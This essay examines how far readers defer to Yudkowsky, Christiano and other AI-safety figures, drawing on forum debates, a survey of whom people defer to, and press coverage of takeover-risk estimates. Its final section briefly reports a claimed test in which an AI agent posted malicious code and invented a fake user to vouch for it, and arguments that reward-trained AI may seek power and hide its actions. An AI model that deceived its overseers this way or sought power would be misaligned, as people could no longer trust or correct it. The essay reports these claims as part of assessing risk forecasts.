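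A third reader said that Yudkowsky had changed their beliefs more than anyone outside their family, and that many of the beliefs that would incline them to accept his next idea had come from him. Such a reader can weigh every argument honestly and still keep agreeing, because the standards for judging them also came from the teacher. For careful readers, this seems a more realistic danger than the automatic justifications in the Rand essay, and a stronger reason to read other authors.

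LessWrong at least differs from Rand's later circle in how it treats critics. The same page lists several dozen posts, many of them critical of the community and some very popular. Scott Alexander's "Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great" (2009) has 252 points, about six times as many as the verse. One exception is the 2012 defence of Rand, which disappeared from the site's list of posts after a handful of downvotes because the software automatically hid unpopular posts. One reader objected that this let a few ideologues bury an opinion.

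### Whether repeating a mantra helps

Yudkowsky suggested repeating the verse as a mantra to resist becoming cultish. One commenter suspected that ritual would do "quite the opposite", and advised him to study people who meet cult-like teachings, find some value in them and still don't join. Another replied that ritual is cultish only when it "reinforces non-thought". This commenter argued that people are born with a need for ritual, that those who deprive themselves of it are more easily drawn into cults, and that scientific culture should therefore have more of it. The same commenter was happy to treat Yudkowsky as a guru, "at least until I get good enough to make advances of my own".

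Neither commenter offered evidence, and their disagreement is partly about what the reciter does. Yudkowsky intended the reciter to say "I was never your city" and then think of a question on which the teacher might be wrong, but someone could instead say it every morning and feel immune, which would make it like the sign on the refrigerator. The first commenter's suggestion was more useful, because comparing people who join with people who don't could show what protects those who don't.

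### Readers who want an authority anyway

In August 2025, Ozy Brennan published something close to that comparison in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article for the magazine *Asterisk*. The article draws on interviews with ten people associated with several groups in or near the rationalist community, and with others who knew the community's early years. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some did no apparent harm, others left members traumatised, and Brennan connects one with six violent deaths. Brennan calls the harmful ones "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing about what counts as a cult.

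Several interviewees thought that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. Brennan reads them as implying that people who learn an art of better thinking can solve their problems and join a small elite who shape humanity's future. But Brennan finds that Yudkowsky "shows little interest in running one". He has kept his distance from community-building. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction.

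Some readers still want an authority. They hope that someone trustworthy will change how they think until they are perfect, and then give them a part in saving humanity. They find a community of ordinary people instead, and some are so disappointed that they attach themselves to anyone who offers more. Yudkowsky's warning may therefore have kept people from gathering around him, but it could not make them stop looking for a guru.

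Distrust of experts can make this worse. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists often think mainstream ways of reaching beliefs are so bad that they should work things out for themselves, but that some can't do this well. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said. Such people have given up society's usual ways of catching errors but still don't use their own judgement.

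One of the organisations had no guru to warn against. People who had been there insisted that no single person was to blame and that the harm came from members subjecting one another to exhausting psychological sessions. Most interviewees blamed beliefs more than manipulation, although Brennan also emphasises isolation. A newcomer who meets four believers and no critics will think that everyone agrees.

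A group house from the community's early days turned out much better. One member had arrived depressed, lonely and out of work, and believed in the cause as sincerely as anyone, but the house helped him recover and learn to program. Brennan concludes that groups tend to stay healthy when their work can visibly fail, as a computer program can, and go wrong when members spend many hours analysing one another. The article therefore advises readers to keep friends outside the community, to keep work, housing and therapy separate, and to check shared beliefs themselves or with an outsider whom nobody in the group introduced.

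Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and a family friend. These ties made the interviews unusually candid, but they may also have led Brennan to describe the wider community and Yudkowsky more favourably. Brennan chose groups that had already attracted attention. No former members of the most violent group were available to interview, and Brennan admits that the account of its inner life is speculative. One interviewee doubted that rationalists were more dysfunctional than other people, and thought they were only "more interestingly dysfunctional", but the article gives no rate of dysfunction for rationalists or for any comparable subculture.

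## How far to defer to Yudkowsky and other AI-safety figures

In 2022 Yudkowsky began saying publicly that advanced AI was almost certain to kill everyone on Earth, and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". He was worried about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. Few of his readers could check the whole case, so they had to decide how much his confidence should raise their own. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, urged caution in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

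Garfinkel thinks newcomers are right to defer to people who know more. He grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did the most to develop the concern. He also notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and often warns against it. But Garfinkel thinks people should give Yudkowsky's view on the size of the risk no more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has studied the subject at length. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, as a percentage. He feared that much higher estimates, if wrong, would lead people to neglect other dangers, make them anxious, and make their community look cultish.

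### Yudkowsky's past forecasts

Garfinkel's case depends on Yudkowsky's track record. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a few programmers with little computing power write an AI that can improve its own code and soon transforms the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thinks later progress fits Hanson's view better.

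Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky, but he still thinks they show that Yudkowsky tends to hold dramatic views too confidently. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had called the 2001 forecast "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky has also told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Others compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years on the problem. His answer seems right, and the old forecast also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

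The 2008 forecast is harder to judge now than it was in 2022. It was wrong about the basement, since leading AI systems need enormous data centres. But Garfinkel also thought that researchers were losing faith in a sudden jump in AI abilities, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, has since moved the other way. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress. Yet in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous decade. His statement is also a forecast, so it doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, but critics can no longer count the predicted jump as a clear miss.

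After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that readers could fairly call his central claim under-supported, because he had listed Yudkowsky's bad forecasts without weighing them against his early insights and years of study. In hindsight, Garfinkel would also have explained how he chose the examples. After commenters suggested a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant, he considered dropping the example about "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from mathematical results on consistent preferences.

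Garfinkel did not withdraw the charge of overconfidence or his claim that many people were deferring to Yudkowsky. His main evidence for the deference was the reaction to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post, which contained few substantial arguments but had a large effect. He couldn't imagine the same post having nearly that effect under another name. This is reasonable evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that the deference was excessive, because readers learn something when someone who has studied a danger for twenty years gives up hope, even if he gives no reasons.

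### Whether original thinkers deserve more weight

Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, thought Garfinkel's conclusion was plainly false. He agreed that too many people adopted Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but he considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that most of the others had no embarrassing forecasts because they had never made any big claims. Ngo said that breaking new ground is unlike forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought deference should mainly help people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done well on that measure because the effective altruism community had moved strongly in his direction over the previous decade.

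Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question. Someone can be unusually innovative without having unusually accurate credences, he argued, and the community had already agreed to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He later added that the first person to take a neglected theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their ideas, and some are early only because they are too confident.

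Another commenter took a position between the two. They thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from about 2004 to 2014, and one of the ten best since. Even so, they advised moving towards his credences without adopting them, which meant thinking "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

Yudkowsky also treats originality as the test of a thinker. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", his 2022 essay on why he expected disaster, he wrote that "what makes somebody a peer of its author" is the ability to write the list from scratch, unprompted, rather than to read it and agree. Apparently nobody else had written one in the roughly five years he had been busy with other things. He allowed one hopeful explanation, that somebody had the knowledge but couldn't write it down clearly. He was sure some of his analysis was mistaken, and thought that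 finding and fixing the flaws would take the same ability.

The master in the verse asks for much the same thing when he tells his pupil to learn as he learned. In both passages, agreement is not enough. But the master in the 2007 verse urges his pupil to transcend him, while Yudkowsky complained in 2022 that nobody seemed to have matched him. That complaint may spur an ambitious reader to do original work, but it also gives everyone else a reason to defer to Yudkowsky, since he is saying that he knows of no equal on the subject.

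### Two calculations

Rohin Shah, also an AI-safety researcher, found Ngo's position too centred on research. A researcher may care mostly about which ideas to explore, but someone who must decide today whether to move money from biosecurity to AI needs probabilities. Preventing a pandemic from ending humanity is of little use if AI ends humanity anyway. If p is the probability that AI does so, the value of that work is multiplied by 1 − p.

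Shah understood Yudkowsky to put p at about 99.99%, which gives a 10,000-fold reduction (1 / 0.0001). Shah's own p was below 50%, which gives a reduction of less than twofold. They would therefore differ by a factor of more than 5,000 on the value of the same work. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and he acknowledged that people might have misremembered it or left out a qualification. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was around 95%, which would give a 20-fold reduction, still at least ten times Shah's.

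Ngo answered with a calculation about another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are correct. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and Ngo gives them 10%. Someone who switched from deferring entirely to Ngo to deferring entirely to Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as highly. But Ngo recommends halving Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, giving the result 30% of the weight, and giving the remaining 70% to people who share Ngo's view:

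0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

This is only about twice the original 0.1, and Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely change a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Under this method, if a supporter gives a project a 90% chance of being right and a critic gives it 10%, their estimates can differ by at most ninefold, however much good the project would do. Shah thought one should compare two actions, including how much each would achieve. The objection is sound, because Ngo's calculation leaves out the size of the benefit.

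Yet Ngo's weights also make the reduction in Shah's example much smaller. Suppose a person gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's supposed 99.99%, without correcting it, and 70% to an estimate of 50%. The probability that humanity survives AI is then 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.35, so the value of biosecurity work falls by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 2 under the 50% estimate alone. Even a person who gives Yudkowsky 99% of the weight gets a factor of about 200. The 10,000-fold reduction applies only to someone who adopts his number completely. Shah suspected that Garfinkel was writing partly for people who gave Yudkowsky's actual views a lot of weight, and those people would gain the most from knowing his record.

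Ngo would not defer by averaging probabilities in this way, because deferring separately on each question can produce plans that don't fit together. He prefers to ask what people with each worldview would recommend, then find a compromise that gives each of them what matters most to them. Yudkowsky's worldview might not receive all the biosecurity money, for example, but it might receive a share of the time spent teaching promising researchers. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model but pointed out that the weights still matter, because cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of a person's resources elsewhere.

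They also disagreed about how to set the weights. Ngo favoured people with coherent worldviews, which he considered rare. Shah replied that most experts are coherent within their own field, and that several conflicting worldviews can all seem compelling, as Scott Alexander found with ancient history. Ngo's method also needs an estimate of how overconfident Yudkowsky is. Ngo assumed a factor of two for the sake of argument. A better estimate would require examining Yudkowsky's old forecasts. Garfinkel did this, but he selected bad ones, and a more representative sample would be preferable.

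### Whom people say they follow

Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades", in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Clarke suspected this had happened with AI timelines, which are predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. People might be treating one another's predictions as independent when they all came from the same ten or so forecasters. One commenter described asking more than a dozen people, in about 2018, why they thought AI would soon reach a certain threshold. They said that smart people they trusted believed it, and a couple of those people had heard it, through others, from Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people's agreement had added almost no evidence beyond his own opinion.

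*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) summarises 91 answers that EA Forum and LessWrong users gave in October 2022 about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasts at the funder Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as Daniel Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky or Holden Karnofsky, who came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall picture.

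Yudkowsky was therefore one influence among several on this question, at least for these respondents. The survey is now old, and it had serious limits from the start. Anyone could answer, so the 91 respondents may not have resembled other forum users. They ranked people but did not say how much weight they gave them. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking they must do before a view counted as their own. One commenter suspected that some claimed to have their own view because that sounds better, and suggested the title "Who do people claim to defer to?" The questions were also about dates, so the answers don't show whose estimates of the danger people accepted.

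Clarke proposes that people say where their numbers come from. By this standard, it is useful to say "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" or to admit not knowing whom to follow. Some forecasters go further and mostly report their independent impressions. In a later forum discussion, one gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Adjusting for other people's opinions would make this forecaster's expected date somewhat later and less certain, but the forecaster usually leaves out most of that adjustment to avoid cascades.

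This habit makes track records harder to compare. Ngo pointed out that people who publish their raw impressions will look more overconfident than people who publish what they think after listening to everyone else. If readers defer to whoever looks best calibrated, meaning the person whose predictions come true about as often as their probabilities imply, they may end up deferring to people who are only deferring to others.

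### Christiano's warning of November 2026

People can quickly lose track of what kind of estimate a number is, as Christiano's recent figures show. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he gave a 4% risk of catastrophic loss of control within a year and 15% within three years. He called these all-things-considered figures and wrote that he had no model that could produce precise estimates.

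In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that by a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth as humans are now, and that any one person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, then asked him for a figure for the next year.

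| Outcome | Period | Assumption | Christiano's estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% | Christiano |
| Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% | Christiano |
| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Patel |
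| Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About one in three | Patel |

Within a week, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) opened with the coin-flip estimate but left out its assumption of rapid development. The first sentence called a coin toss perhaps the best odds of averting a takeover "over the next year or so". The article quotes the assumption further down, along with Christiano's estimate of "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome within a year, in which AI prevents people from living normally. But a reader who stopped after the first sentence would think the risk of a takeover in the next year was about 50%, when Christiano had told Patel it was closer to 10%.

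The comparison between 10% and 1% also became more exact when Constantin (2026) turned it into a single number in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano may well have meant roughly 10%, since he had become more worried and cited hundreds of new mathematical results by AI in about a month. But his September figure of 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, so his words alone don't show how much his estimate had changed.

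Christiano's position at OpenAI was repeated along with his numbers. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, gave his board title in the headline and very little of his argument. Christiano had been speaking about most people in the room, but the headline addressed every reader as "you". Like Yudkowsky, he could discourage people from relying on his standing but could not stop them. Constantin reported that he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. In September he had asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and not to treat his joining as an endorsement.

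Some readers considered both Christiano's standing and his arguments. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Christiano's reputation and his former job as head of AI safety at a US government institute gave his words "considerable weight". Häggström then set out the reasoning so that readers could assess it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave readers less to assess in September when he told the BBC, according to Semafor, that a one-in-ten chance that humanity dies out was "not unreasonable". A scientist at the AI company Anthropic had made a similar comment the day before. Hinton may have had his own grounds, but a reader who counts the two statements as independent estimates could be making the mistake Clarke described.

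Christiano did give reasons, and outsiders can check some of them. He argues that AI companies train their systems to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing. Field reports his example of a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a test and then invented a second user to vouch for it. He also argues that the companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. As evidence, he told Patel that unsophisticated intruders had recently broken into both OpenAI and Anthropic.

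A reader who accepts all of this still cannot derive the 10% figure from it, and must either make a rough guess or defer to somebody. The case for a pause depends much less on the exact number, since weak security would be a reason to stop even if the figure were 4%. Christiano admitted that few people share his view on pausing, so someone who defers to him will reach a different conclusion from someone who defers to the field as a whole.
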